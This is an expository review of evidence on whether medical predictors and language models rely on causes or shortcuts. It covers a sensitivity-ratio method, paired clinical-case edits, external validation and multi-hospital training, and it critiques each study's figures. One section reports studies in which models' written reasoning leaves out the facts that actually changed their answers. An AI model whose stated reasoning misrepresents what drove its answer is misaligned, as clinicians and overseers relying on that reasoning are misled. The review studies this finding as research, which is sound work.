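These tests examine which variables affect the predictor's output, but finding out which variables cause the disease requires other evidence. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio, a method that would answer both questions for a trained predictor using only data from several environments.

Take several hospitals and choose one as the reference. To test a variable such as blood pressure, replace the value of each patient at another hospital with a random value from the reference hospital, leave the patient's other data unchanged, and record how far the output moves. The average movement, ignoring its direction, is the predictor's sensitivity to that variable at that hospital. After repeating this for every hospital except the reference, calculate

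ratio = variance of the sensitivities ÷ (mean of the sensitivities)².

The method classifies a variable as causal if the ratio is zero, meaning that the sensitivity is the same everywhere, and as spurious if the ratio is above zero. The method assumes that causes have the same distribution at every hospital, while the distributions of spurious variables shift with local equipment and habits.

An obvious objection is that a linear predictor multiplies each variable by a fixed weight. If its sensitivity is therefore constant for every variable, the method should call them all causal, including the spurious ones. This would be right if sensitivity meant the weight, or the change in output per unit of the variable. But Vlontzos and colleagues define it by swapping in values from another hospital, so for a linear predictor

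sensitivity = |weight| × average difference between the two hospitals' values.

The average difference can vary between hospitals even though the weight is the same, so the objection fails. But the formula shows a more serious problem. Suppose image brightness has a standard deviation of 1 at every hospital, and its mean is 1 higher at hospital A and 2 higher at hospital B than at the reference hospital.

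| Weight of brightness in the predictor | Sensitivity at A | Sensitivity at B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 14 | 21 | 0.04 |

The second predictor relies on brightness a hundred times as heavily as the first, but the ratio is the same because the weight cancels out. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as an advantage because the method can detect a spurious variable with a small weight. But for a linear predictor, the ratio then contains no information about how much the predictor relies on a variable. As long as the weight isn't zero, one could calculate the ratio from the hospitals' data without the predictor.

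The ratio is also unreliable for causes whose distributions differ between hospitals. If patients' ages differed in the same way as brightness in the example, age would also have a ratio of 0.04, and the method would classify age as spurious even if ageing caused the disease. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and restrict the method to settings where causes have stable distributions. This restriction is severe in medicine because hospitals often differ in their patients' ages and degrees of illness.

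The method can also make the opposite error and call a spurious variable causal. The paper opens with a readmission predictor that relies on the day of the week, because one hospital's weekend triage concentrated the more severe cases. But if all the hospitals have the same mix of weekdays among their patients, swapping days between them has the same average effect everywhere. A linear predictor's ratio for the day of the week would then be zero, and the method would call the day causal. The method can also miss a spurious variable when shifts are equal in size, for instance if brightness is 1 higher than the reference at one hospital and 1 lower at another. With only two hospitals, there is just one sensitivity to calculate, so the ratio is always zero.

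The method works when its assumptions hold. In simulations with at least five environments and shifts of at least one standard deviation, it separated causal from spurious variables perfectly. It also gave broadly similar rankings for five types of predictor, including neural networks. For nonlinear predictors, the weight may not cancel exactly, so the ratio can depend partly on the predictor.

Vlontzos and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets, neither of them medical. The first covers bicycle rentals, and they considered 8 of its 12 variables causal. In the method's best versions, an average of 75% of the seven variables it ranked most likely to be causal were among these eight, compared with 67% for seven variables picked at random. The best AUROC for separating these eight from the other four was 69%. In the second dataset, on wine quality, the share of top-ranked variables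 considered causal was 57% at best, compared with 55% for random picks.

The bicycle data also violate the method's main assumption. Vlontzos and colleagues count temperature among the causes of bicycle rentals, but they split the data into environments by month, and the average temperature differs by 6 to 9 °C between environments.

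## What do altered patient cases reveal about language models?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text and can diagnose a patient from a written description. Testers can make counterfactual edits more precisely in text than in images, where editing software may alter more than they intended. A clinician can replace one sentence in a case and see exactly what changed.

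Such edits allow two kinds of test. In a sensitivity test, the clinician changes a finding so that a different diagnosis becomes correct, and the model should switch to it. In an invariance test, the clinician changes a detail that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the model should keep its answer.

A model needs to pass both invariance and sensitivity tests. One that answers "pneumonia" to every case passes every invariance test because its answer never changes, so it would appear unbiased about sex or race. But it fails every sensitivity test in which the new correct diagnosis is a disease other than pneumonia. A model that picks diagnoses at random changes its answer after nearly every edit, so a sensitivity test should count only a switch to the new correct diagnosis as a pass. *ROUNDS* (2026) applies the same standard when testing how models respond to clinicians' advice: a useful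 model corrects its errors but keeps a correct diagnosis when the advice is misleading.

### Changing the decisive finding

In one patient case, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse and low blood oxygen. He and a relative have both had a pneumothorax before, so the likely diagnosis is another pneumothorax. The altered case replaces his earlier pneumothorax with a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Such a clot can travel to the lungs, so the intended diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Everything else stays the same, including the relative's pneumothorax, which is now a distractor.

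In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 such pairs covering 49 diseases. They started from DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated patients, and kept cases in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival had nearly equal probabilities. They then used a language model to replace the finding that best distinguished the two diagnoses with a finding typical of the rival. They kept a pair if at least two of three other models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged that the edited case pointed to the rival.

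Chen and colleagues tested 15 models, including three leading commercial ones from 2025, and two systems in which several copies of a model work together. The last two columns of the table are derived from the figures they report.

| Model | Original case correct | Both cases correct | If original correct: kept old diagnosis | If original correct: gave new diagnosis | If original correct: gave a third diagnosis |
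|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B (a small medical model) | 15% | 3% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger preconceptions and are therefore more likely to keep the old diagnosis when a case is altered. Their table does not support this well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5, but it gave a third diagnosis in those cases and found the new one no more often. Lingshu-7B kept the old diagnosis least often of the 15 models, yet it solved only 3% of the case pairs. So a model can have a low rate of keeping the old diagnosis because it gives other wrong diagnoses.

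The new "correct" answer is also open to dispute, because adding evidence for a rival diagnosis doesn't always make it the most probable one. To use invented numbers, if pneumothorax were 20 times as likely as pulmonary embolism in a young man with these symptoms and no relevant history, and a past clot made an embolism 10 times as likely, pneumothorax would still be twice as likely as an embolism after the edit. The original answers are uncertain too, since Chen and colleagues deliberately chose near-ties, which may be why even GPT-5 got only 54% of them right.

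Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs against seven criteria, including whether the diagnoses were appropriate. Chen and colleagues report that 96.1% of pairs passed, but the true share can't be above 94.3%, because a pair had to meet every criterion and only 94.3% met the hardest one. Either figure suggests that few pairs contain gross errors. But agreeing that a given diagnosis is appropriate is easier than choosing it over a similar one, so the check doesn't measure how often a doctor would solve the pairs unaided.

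For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians, rather than a language model, wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and children's illnesses, in the words of a patient or parent. They created the second case in each pair by making the smallest edit to the first, such as changing a symptom, its severity or its timing, that would make a different diagnosis correct. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, marked the answers.

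| Model | Original case correct | Both cases correct | Edited case wrong, if original correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 61% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 58% | 26% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72% | 47% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76% | 46% | 40% |
| GLM-5 | 55% | 27% | 50% |

Adewuyi and colleagues define "diagnostic fixation" as keeping the first diagnosis when the correct one has changed. But the rate they report, in the last column, counts every wrong answer to the edited case, including diagnoses other than the first one. By that broader measure, the rate is 71% for GPT-5 on the MedEinst pairs and 26% for GPT-5.4 on the clinicians' cases in Adewuyi and colleagues' study. No model was tested on both sets, so we cannot tell whether the rate is lower because the newer model is better or because the clinicians' cases are clearer.

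Even the broader rate may reflect hard cases rather than fixation. Adewuyi and colleagues give full counts for GPT-4o, an older model, combined with a system that looks up medical guidelines. It solved 167 of the 217 original cases (77%) but only 139 of the edited ones (64%), so the edited cases were harder. Success on the original made no difference to success on the edited case. The model solved the edited case in 107 of the 167 pairs where it had solved the original and in 32 of the 50 where it had not, which is 64% in both groups. The shared details may have made the edited cases harder by pulling the model towards the old diagnosis, but testing that would require counting how many wrong answers were the old diagnosis.

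The results still matter for interpreting accuracy figures, because the best model on its own correctly diagnosed 82% of the original cases but solved both cases in only 61% of pairs.

### Asking the model to write the edit

In a reversed version of the sensitivity test, the model has to identify which change would alter its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. After answering a question, each model had to make the smallest realistic change to it that would make another option correct, and then answer the edited version.

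One question asks for the loading dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a patient who weighs 50 kg. The answer is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. To reach the target answer of 3,000 units, MedGemma 27B, a medical model, correctly doubled the patient's weight to 100 kg. But only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) succeeded. In 385 of the 672 failures, the model's answer to the edited question did not move towards the target, and in 175 the model had changed too much of the case.

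This skill was not closely related to exam performance. MedGemma answered 87% of the original questions correctly and succeeded in 63% of its edits, while DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B answered 82% correctly but succeeded in 10% of its edits.

Some tasks may have had no good solution, because the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer. One question describes a man with patchy inflammation of the bowel, typical of Crohn's disease, and asks which biopsy finding is most specific to his condition. The target was a kind of inflammation that occurs in several bowel diseases, so probably no small change would make it the most specific finding. GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman and kept its original answer. No clinician checked the edits. The test gives some evidence of a model's ability to explain what would change a diagnosis, but little about which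 findings determine its own diagnoses.

### Changing something irrelevant

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also ran an invariance test. They added a phrase such as "a 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of each question and checked whether the answer changed. Across six combinations of sex and race, 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20%) changed. The rates they list for the individual models average 36%. These rates can't be the same measure, because every model contributed 900 comparisons and the average would then be 20%.

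Many of these edits were relevant to the case. The software often inserted an age of 45 regardless of the age in the original, so one question began with a 45-year-old white man and continued with a 25-year-old woman who had double vision. MedGemma changed its answer, but the case no longer made sense. Contradictions can affect good models too. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that contradictory information changed nine of GPT-5's answers, five of them in cases that three other leading models still got right. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also used a setting that adds randomness to answers from at least some of the models, so part of the 20% may be ordinary variation between runs. They acknowledge that their result does not isolate the effect of race or sex.

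In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) used a simpler task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had a certain disease. They asked each question twice, once describing the patient as male and once as female. Across 16 diseases, the two answers differed for 25% of the summaries. The rate was lowest for gout (10%) and highest for hypertension (54%).

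Sex should not matter here, even for diseases more common in one sex, because the task is to determine whether the summary documents the disease. Gout is much more common in men, yet its rate was the lowest, so the model was probably not just applying what it had learned about who gets which disease. However, the summary was the same in both versions, so its pronouns may have contradicted the stated sex in one of them.

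Sakib and colleagues also developed a correction. A language model processes text in successive layers, and their method measures the model's preference for "yes" or "no" at different layers. Depending on how that preference changes across layers, the method shifts the final answer in one direction or leaves it unchanged. This lowered the share of answers that depended on sex from 25.1% to 21.5%. Rewording the prompt without the correction lowered it to 21.2%, so the measured effect of sex depends on how the question is worded. Combining the two lowered it to 16.1%.

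In a second task, the model had to decide whether a note recorded drug use. Removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of its answers. Smoking and drinking often accompany drug use, but mentioning them is not the same as recording drug use, so the model was using them as a shortcut. The correction reduced the share of changed answers to 16.8%.

An irrelevant detail can also affect a model's diagnosis indirectly, by supporting a competing one. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), deleting entries about skin and rashes from hernia cases could shift a model's diagnosis away from skin diseases and allergies and back towards hernia.

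Doctors may also change their decisions after irrelevant edits, so a fair test needs to compare models with humans. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) and *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compare models with clinicians on texts whose tone or mention of gender has changed. *The MedPerturb Dataset* used Llama 3 8B to rewrite the texts and told it to make no other changes. It also excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where sex is relevant. The rewriting model may still have altered the medical content despite the instruction.

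### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor might read it to check that the model used the right findings, but this works only if the text reflects what led to the answer.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They first edited the questions, for example by changing the patient's age, turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever" or replacing "acute" with "chronic". For 11 models, they recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edits.

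| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one example, Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

The 72.9% is less alarming than it looks, because two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions considered the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually right, which makes this closer to an invariance test than a sensitivity test. A doctor might also not mention a changed age that made no difference. When Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis by having a language model judge whether the reasoning used the new fact in any wording, the figure rose slightly, to 74.3%. Neither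 method can detect a fact that a model took into account but did not mention.

The 16.6% is harder to dismiss, because in those cases the model changed its answer without mentioning the edit in its reasoning. This also affects how to interpret the MedEinst results, where Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5's reasoning left out the decisive finding in over 35% of the errors they analysed. They describe this as blindness to the evidence, but if reasoning can omit a fact that changed the answer, an omission doesn't prove that the model ignored the fact.

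Xu and colleagues then deleted steps, changed numbers or reordered text in the models' reasoning, and let the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they asked nine models to answer without any reasoning, the median model did 0.4 points better.

These results suggest that the models did not need their written reasoning for these questions, but they do not show that such reasoning never matters. The models could still see the question when their reasoning was damaged, so they could redo the missing work. If a model could answer equally well without reasoning, the damage would also have little effect. Cases that a model can solve only by working through them would be a stronger test. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative" because it does not determine the answer, but they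 do not claim that it misleads readers.

### Memorised questions and newer models

Exam questions are often public and may be in a model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer may repeat it after the question is edited, which looks like reliance on a clinical shortcut. Xu and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by reordering the answer options for GPT-4o mini, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 39%. The drop could mean that the model had memorised which letter was correct, or that it tends to choose options in certain positions.

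*CaseScope* (2026), a test of diagnosis from pathology images and text, also varied the order of the answer options. Four commercial models answered 57% to 78% of questions correctly with a single order, but only 32% to 62% correctly in all ten orders. The second measure is strict, since a model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would be right in all ten orders only 60% of the time. Still, multiple-choice results clearly depend on more than the patient's findings.

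Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the results on newly written cases. Clinicians wrote every MamaBench case themselves, and the models still often got one case in a pair right and the other wrong. Chen and colleagues started from public data, but a model that had memorised the answers should have got far more than 54% of the original cases right.

Most of these studies tested models that are no longer the newest. Sakib and colleagues used only small models, and most of those in the reasoning audit date from 2024. The most recent leading models in the five main studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, which were tested in MamaBench. None of the five studies tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested all three, and the two Claude models each diagnosed 90.7% of its cases correctly. But it measures diagnosis and the steps leading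 to it, not responses to paired edits, so it cannot show whether the models would change their diagnoses if the decisive finding were different.

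## Is good performance at a new hospital evidence that a predictor relies on causes?

Paired edits test one detail at a time, and someone has to choose the detail. A more common check is external validation, in which researchers test a finished predictor on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The predictor's accuracy should hold there if it relies on causes, and fall if it relies on a scanner or on one ward's habits. A mathematical result supports this expectation, but only under strict conditions.

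### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose a predictor uses all the direct causes of the outcome and nothing else, and that these causes produce the outcome in the same way at every hospital. Hospitals may differ in any other respect, by any amount. Then no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error:

largest error of the causal predictor at any hospital ≤ largest error of any other predictor at any hospital.

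"Any hospital" includes imaginary ones, however extreme. A small example shows why the guarantee holds and how little it may matter in practice. Let X be a patient's past smoking, Y the damage to the lungs and S a breathlessness score from a questionnaire, with

Y = X + noise

S = aY + noise,

where X and both noise terms average zero and have a variance of 1. The number a describes how strongly the questionnaire responds to lung damage. Developers train two predictors at a hospital where a = 1. The first uses only X, and its best prediction of Y is X itself. Its mean squared error is 1 at every hospital, because the noise in Y is all that it misses. The second uses both variables, and its best prediction is (X + S)/2. At a hospital with a different value of a, its error is

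1.5 − 1.5a + 0.5a².

| Value of a at the new hospital | Error using X | Error using X and S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

As a becomes more extreme, the second error grows without limit, so the predictor that uses only the cause has the better worst case. But the predictor that uses the symptom is more accurate when a is between about 0.38 and 2.62. It would therefore do better in external validation at a hospital with a less sensitive questionnaire, where a = 0.5.

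The worst case, a value of −1, is more relevant to some non-causal variables than to others. It would mean that patients with worse lungs report less breathlessness, which is hard to imagine for a real symptom. A reversal is easier to imagine for a shortcut, because a second hospital might use its portable scanner mainly for healthy patients.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested that question on 16 tasks with data in tables, such as survey answers and hospital records. Eight tasks were about health: diabetes, high blood pressure, death in hospital, length of stay in intensive care, readmission, sepsis, lead in children's blood and use of medical services. The others covered subjects such as income, unemployment and voting.

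They sorted the variables using published research, official health advice and the help of a medical practitioner. A variable counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. The "arguably causal" group added variables that the outcome may also affect, and variables with a plausible but uncertain effect. Variables were anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects them and the reverse is hard to argue for. The diabetes task had 25 variables in all:

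| Group | Variables in the diabetes task |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Sex, education, former smoking, marital status |
| Arguably causal (17, including those 4) | Also obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, mental health and others |
| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained predictors on some environments and tested them on another. The environments were often groups of patients. In the diabetes task, they were racial groups. The new environment was people who were overweight or obese in the blood-pressure task, and patients insured by Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, in the hospital-death task. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and chose among them using only their accuracy in the original environments.

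| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all variables was at least as accurate as using causal ones, in both old and new environments | 16 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in the new environment with all variables than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell less with causal variables than with all variables | 1 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal variables to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |

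"At least as accurate" allows for statistical error. Accuracy fell less with causal variables in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where the causal predictor predicted survival for everyone.

Adding anti-causal variables improved the other predictors, even though anti-causal variables alone did no better in the old environments than always predicting the most common outcome. In two of the five tasks, they did very badly in the new environment. Nastl and Hardt find the improvement astonishing, but measuring performance by accuracy may explain part of it. Suppose high blood pressure doubles a person's chance of diabetes from 15% to 30%. A predictor that uses only blood pressure still predicts "no diabetes" for everyone, because no one's risk exceeds 50%. If the predictor also uses obesity and inactivity, high blood pressure may raise an obese, inactive person's risk above 50% and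 change the prediction.

Nastl and Hardt also tested methods designed to find causes. Five were training methods that look for relations that stay the same across environments, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM). None improved on ordinary training with the arguably causal variables in any of the eight tasks that had enough environments to use them. The causal discovery algorithms rarely returned any causes. PC returned at least one in 4 of 14 tasks, FCI in 1 of 14 and invariant causal prediction in 1 of 6. PC also classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although the effect more plausibly runs the other way.

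Nastl and Hardt then checked whether their conclusion depended on how they had sorted the variables. It held when they moved single variables in or out of the causal groups. It also held when they tried 500 random selections of variables per task, except for a few selections in a task about pupils' answers to online exercises. The selections that did better in that task all left out the skill that the exercise tested, even though that skill is very clearly a cause of a correct answer.

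### How far the tasks test the theory

The guarantee applies to a predictor that has all the direct causes, and the causal groups were far from complete. The two intensive-care tasks had 7,491 variables, of which Nastl and Hardt labelled five as causal. For death in hospital, these were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. A predictor restricted to them cannot distinguish a patient in septic shock from one recovering after routine surgery. Its poor accuracy results from a very cautious definition of "causal" and would be expected even if the theory were correct.

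In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal predictor almost always gave the most common answer. Such a predictor relies on no patient data, so its performance in a new environment depends only on how common the outcome is there.

The arguably causal group is a fairer test, but in several health tasks it contained almost all the variables (39 of 40 for sepsis, 42 of 46 for readmission and 6 of 7 for lead in children's blood). Similar results with all variables and with the arguably causal ones are unsurprising when the two sets differ by one variable. The sets differ more in the intensive-care tasks, which have 1,445 arguably causal variables. However, Nastl and Hardt describe the vital signs among them as proxies for the patient's health, so even this group includes signs of illness as well as causes of death.

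Some labels are debatable too. Health insurance is labeled an effect of diabetes because treatment is expensive. But the outcome is a diagnosis, and people with insurance may be more likely to see a doctor and get one. Testing one mislabeled variable at a time would not reveal the combined effect of many such mistakes.

The differences in accuracy were also small in some tasks. For diabetes, every version was roughly 82% to 84% accurate in the new group, including a rule that always predicted "no diabetes". Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people with and without the outcome. Their conclusions stayed the same, but the best diabetes predictors reached only about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

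These limits weaken the study as evidence against causal prediction in general. But external validation still does not test whether a predictor relies on causes, because in all 16 tasks a predictor that was free to use non-causal variables did at least as well in the new environment as one limited to causal variables. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. In their simulations, as in the breathlessness example, causal variables gave the best results only after a strong shift.

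They also suggest a reason why using all the variables works. If environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best prediction for each kind may be the same everywhere, but only if each kind's risk also stays the same. That risk can change, as in the first section's example, where people with the same sign are likely to be ill if the disease is common and unlikely to be ill if it is rare.

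Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases where causal knowledge might help more. One is the pneumonia data, in which asthma looked protective because patients with asthma received better care. The other is a Boston hospital that changed its record system in 2008. Models trained on raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change, but models stayed fairly accurate if their developers had first merged different recordings of the same bodily measurement. Merging recordings does not separate causes from non-causes, so this result supports consistent measurement more directly than it supports relying on causes.

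### When important causes are missing

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden confounding. Health data usually lack some causes of the outcome, and these missing causes often affect the recorded variables too. If they are more common at a new hospital, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome changes, and the guarantee no longer applies.

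The breathlessness example shows how a non-causal variable can then help. Suppose that unrecorded air pollution near the new hospital raises every patient's lung damage by 1, while the questionnaire works as it did in training (a = 1). The error of the smoking-only predictor doubles from 1 to 2. The error of the predictor that also uses breathlessness rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because patients with more damage are more breathless whatever caused the damage.

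A hidden common cause can also reverse an apparent relation. Suppose three hospitals give stroke patients an average of 2, 4 and 6 hours of therapy a week, and the patients' average recovery scores are 8, 6 and 4. Within each hospital, an extra hour raises a patient's score by 1 point. The scores fall from one hospital to the next because the hospitals with sicker patients give more therapy. If hours vary little within each hospital, a regression on the combined data will wrongly conclude that therapy harms recovery. Adding the hospital's average hours as an input corrects this:

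recovery = 10 + patient's hours − 2 × hospital's average hours.

Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation with the same kind of reversal. A regression on the recorded cause alone gave the wrong direction, and methods designed for new environments, including IRM, gave similar results. Adding summaries of each environment, such as the average of the recorded variable, recovered the right direction. Adding a variable informative about the hidden cause improved predictions further. They also prove that, when hidden confounding shifts, relations that are the same everywhere are not enough for the best predictions.

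This is a good explanation of why non-causal variables can help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep helping. In the therapy example, a hospital with very ill patients might give an average of only 2 hours a week because it is short of staff. The formula would then predict good recoveries, because it uses a low average as a sign of mild strokes. A direct measure of severity would be safer if hospitals record it in the same way.

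A study of critical care seems to offer further support for using all available variables. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) predicted six outcomes, including sepsis and kidney injury, using data from 263,025 hospital admissions. They trained on patients aged 75 or younger and tested on patients aged 76 or older. Their method learned a causal graph and classified between 17 and 27 of the 39 input variables as direct causes, depending on the outcome. The version restricted to those variables matched or beat existing methods in most comparisons, and a version that used all 39 did better still. The results were similar when they trained on admissions before 2014 and tested on later ones.

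But the selected variables are not causes in the sense used here, because Cheng and colleagues count a variable as a cause if changing it changes the network's prediction. Raskutti and colleagues call this functional relevance. The method also assumes that outcomes never affect the recorded variables. It lists creatinine among the direct causes of acute kidney injury, although creatinine rises because the kidneys are failing and doctors use it to diagnose the injury. The study therefore compares a shorter list of useful variables with a longer one. The extra variables helped with older patients and with later patients, but this does not show that non-causal variables outperform causes.

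### Tests that contain no harmful shift

Another reply is that researchers have been testing on the wrong data. In many benchmarks built to test predictors in new environments, the models that are most accurate in the old environment are also the most accurate in the new one. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models' results lie close to a rising line when plotted. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that these benchmarks lack the shifts that would make spurious correlations harmful. They conclude that the benchmarks cannot measure resistance to such correlations, even though the pattern seems to suggest that the correlations do little harm.

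According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, performance in a new environment can stand in for a test of causal reliance only if the non-causal correlations are reversed there or have become weak enough relative to the noise. The breathlessness example needs the same kind of condition. A hospital with a = 0.5 has a different relation between damage and symptom, but the symptom still improves the prediction. Using the symptom would make the prediction worse only at a hospital with a below 0.38 or above 2.62.

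Average accuracy can hide the harm even when the test set includes a harmful shift. Suppose a new hospital has 1,000 patients, and scanner and illness are linked as in training for 900 of them but the opposite way for the other 100. A predictor that relies on the scanner is right for about 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 88.5% overall. A predictor that uses only the real sign of illness is right for about 85% of both groups. The first predictor has the higher overall accuracy, even though it is wrong for about 70 of the 100 patients with the reversed link.

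*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method for finding such groups. In widely used datasets, it found subsets of the new environment's data on which models that were more accurate in the old environment were less accurate. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test data. The search can also turn up hard cases that any model would get wrong, so the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, according to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT LIDS. A hospital would still have to find out what the patients in a subset have in common before blaming a particular shortcut.

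These arguments do not show that causal training methods would outperform ordinary training on better tests. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. When the correlation was extreme, ordinarily trained models relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. Models trained with methods designed for new environments did better, but still much worse than models trained ordinarily on data without the spurious correlation. With weaker correlations, these methods had no significant advantage. So a harmful shift can expose a model's reliance on a shortcut even when none of the available methods removes it.

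### Training on the second hospital as well

When a predictor fails at a new hospital, adding that hospital's patients to the training data can make matters worse, as Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less*. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as a hospital, and nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For every ordered pair of hospitals and every label, they compared a network trained on the first hospital with one trained on both, for a total of 108 comparisons.

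They measured accuracy separately in four groups, ill and well patients at each hospital, and reported the lowest of the four. In 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), this worst-group accuracy fell when they added training images from the second hospital, even though the test patients came from the same two hospitals. When they kept the total number of training images constant, it fell in 51%.

The likely reason is that diseases are more common in some collections than in others, so in the combined data the source of an image helps predict the disease. Pneumonia, for instance, appears in 6.8% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 1.3% of the NIH images. Even from an 8 × 8 pixel patch at the centre of the image, a network trained to recognise the source picked the right one of the four collections 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

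A network can detect the clue without using it for diagnosis, so Compton and colleagues looked at which patients lost accuracy. A rule that calls every image from the high-disease hospital ill and every image from the other hospital well is right only about the ill patients at the first and the well patients at the second. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, the network became more accurate on those patients and less accurate on the others.

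Worst-group accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because it also depends on how readily a network predicts the disease. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 16%, which suggests that many networks rarely predicted it. Adding a hospital where pneumonia is rare lowers its overall frequency in the training data, and this alone may make a network predict it less often. But a general drop in pneumonia predictions would lower accuracy for ill patients at both hospitals, including those whom the hospital rule classifies correctly. A shortcut therefore better explains the pattern in the 37 comparisons.

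Compton and colleagues also balanced the data by removing images of healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease was equally common at both. This beat the unbalanced combination in 45 of the 47 comparisons, but it beat training on the first hospital alone in only 33. Balancing also makes the disease more common in the training data as a whole, so we cannot credit all of the improvement to removing the shortcut. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had helped, probably because it discarded data.

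These results also affect what counts as external validation, because a model trained on a hospital's images may achieve good average accuracy there partly by recognising the hospital. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on two hospitals improved average accuracy and AUROC on their combined patients. Both findings can be true, because average performance can rise while predictions get worse for ill patients at the low-disease hospital.

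### Interpreting a result from a new hospital

Good performance at a new hospital rules out only shortcuts that would have failed there. The portable-scanner rule was 95% accurate at the first hospital. At a second hospital, the portable scanner might take 90% of the images of ill patients and 10% of the images of well ones, because sick people everywhere have trouble walking to the fixed scanner. The rule would then be 90% accurate, still better than the real sign, which is 85% accurate. Ten more hospitals that use portable scanners in a similar way would give the same result, and a reader might mistake the ten successes for strong evidence that the predictor detects the disease.

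Poor performance at a new hospital does not prove that a predictor relies on spurious variables either. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis predictor that becomes inaccurate at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. This could happen even if the predictor used only vital signs that reflect the illness. Calibrating the monitors would help, but retraining the predictor to ignore shortcuts would not. Accuracy can also fall because the disease is rarer, the patients have milder cases or the second hospital defines the outcome differently.

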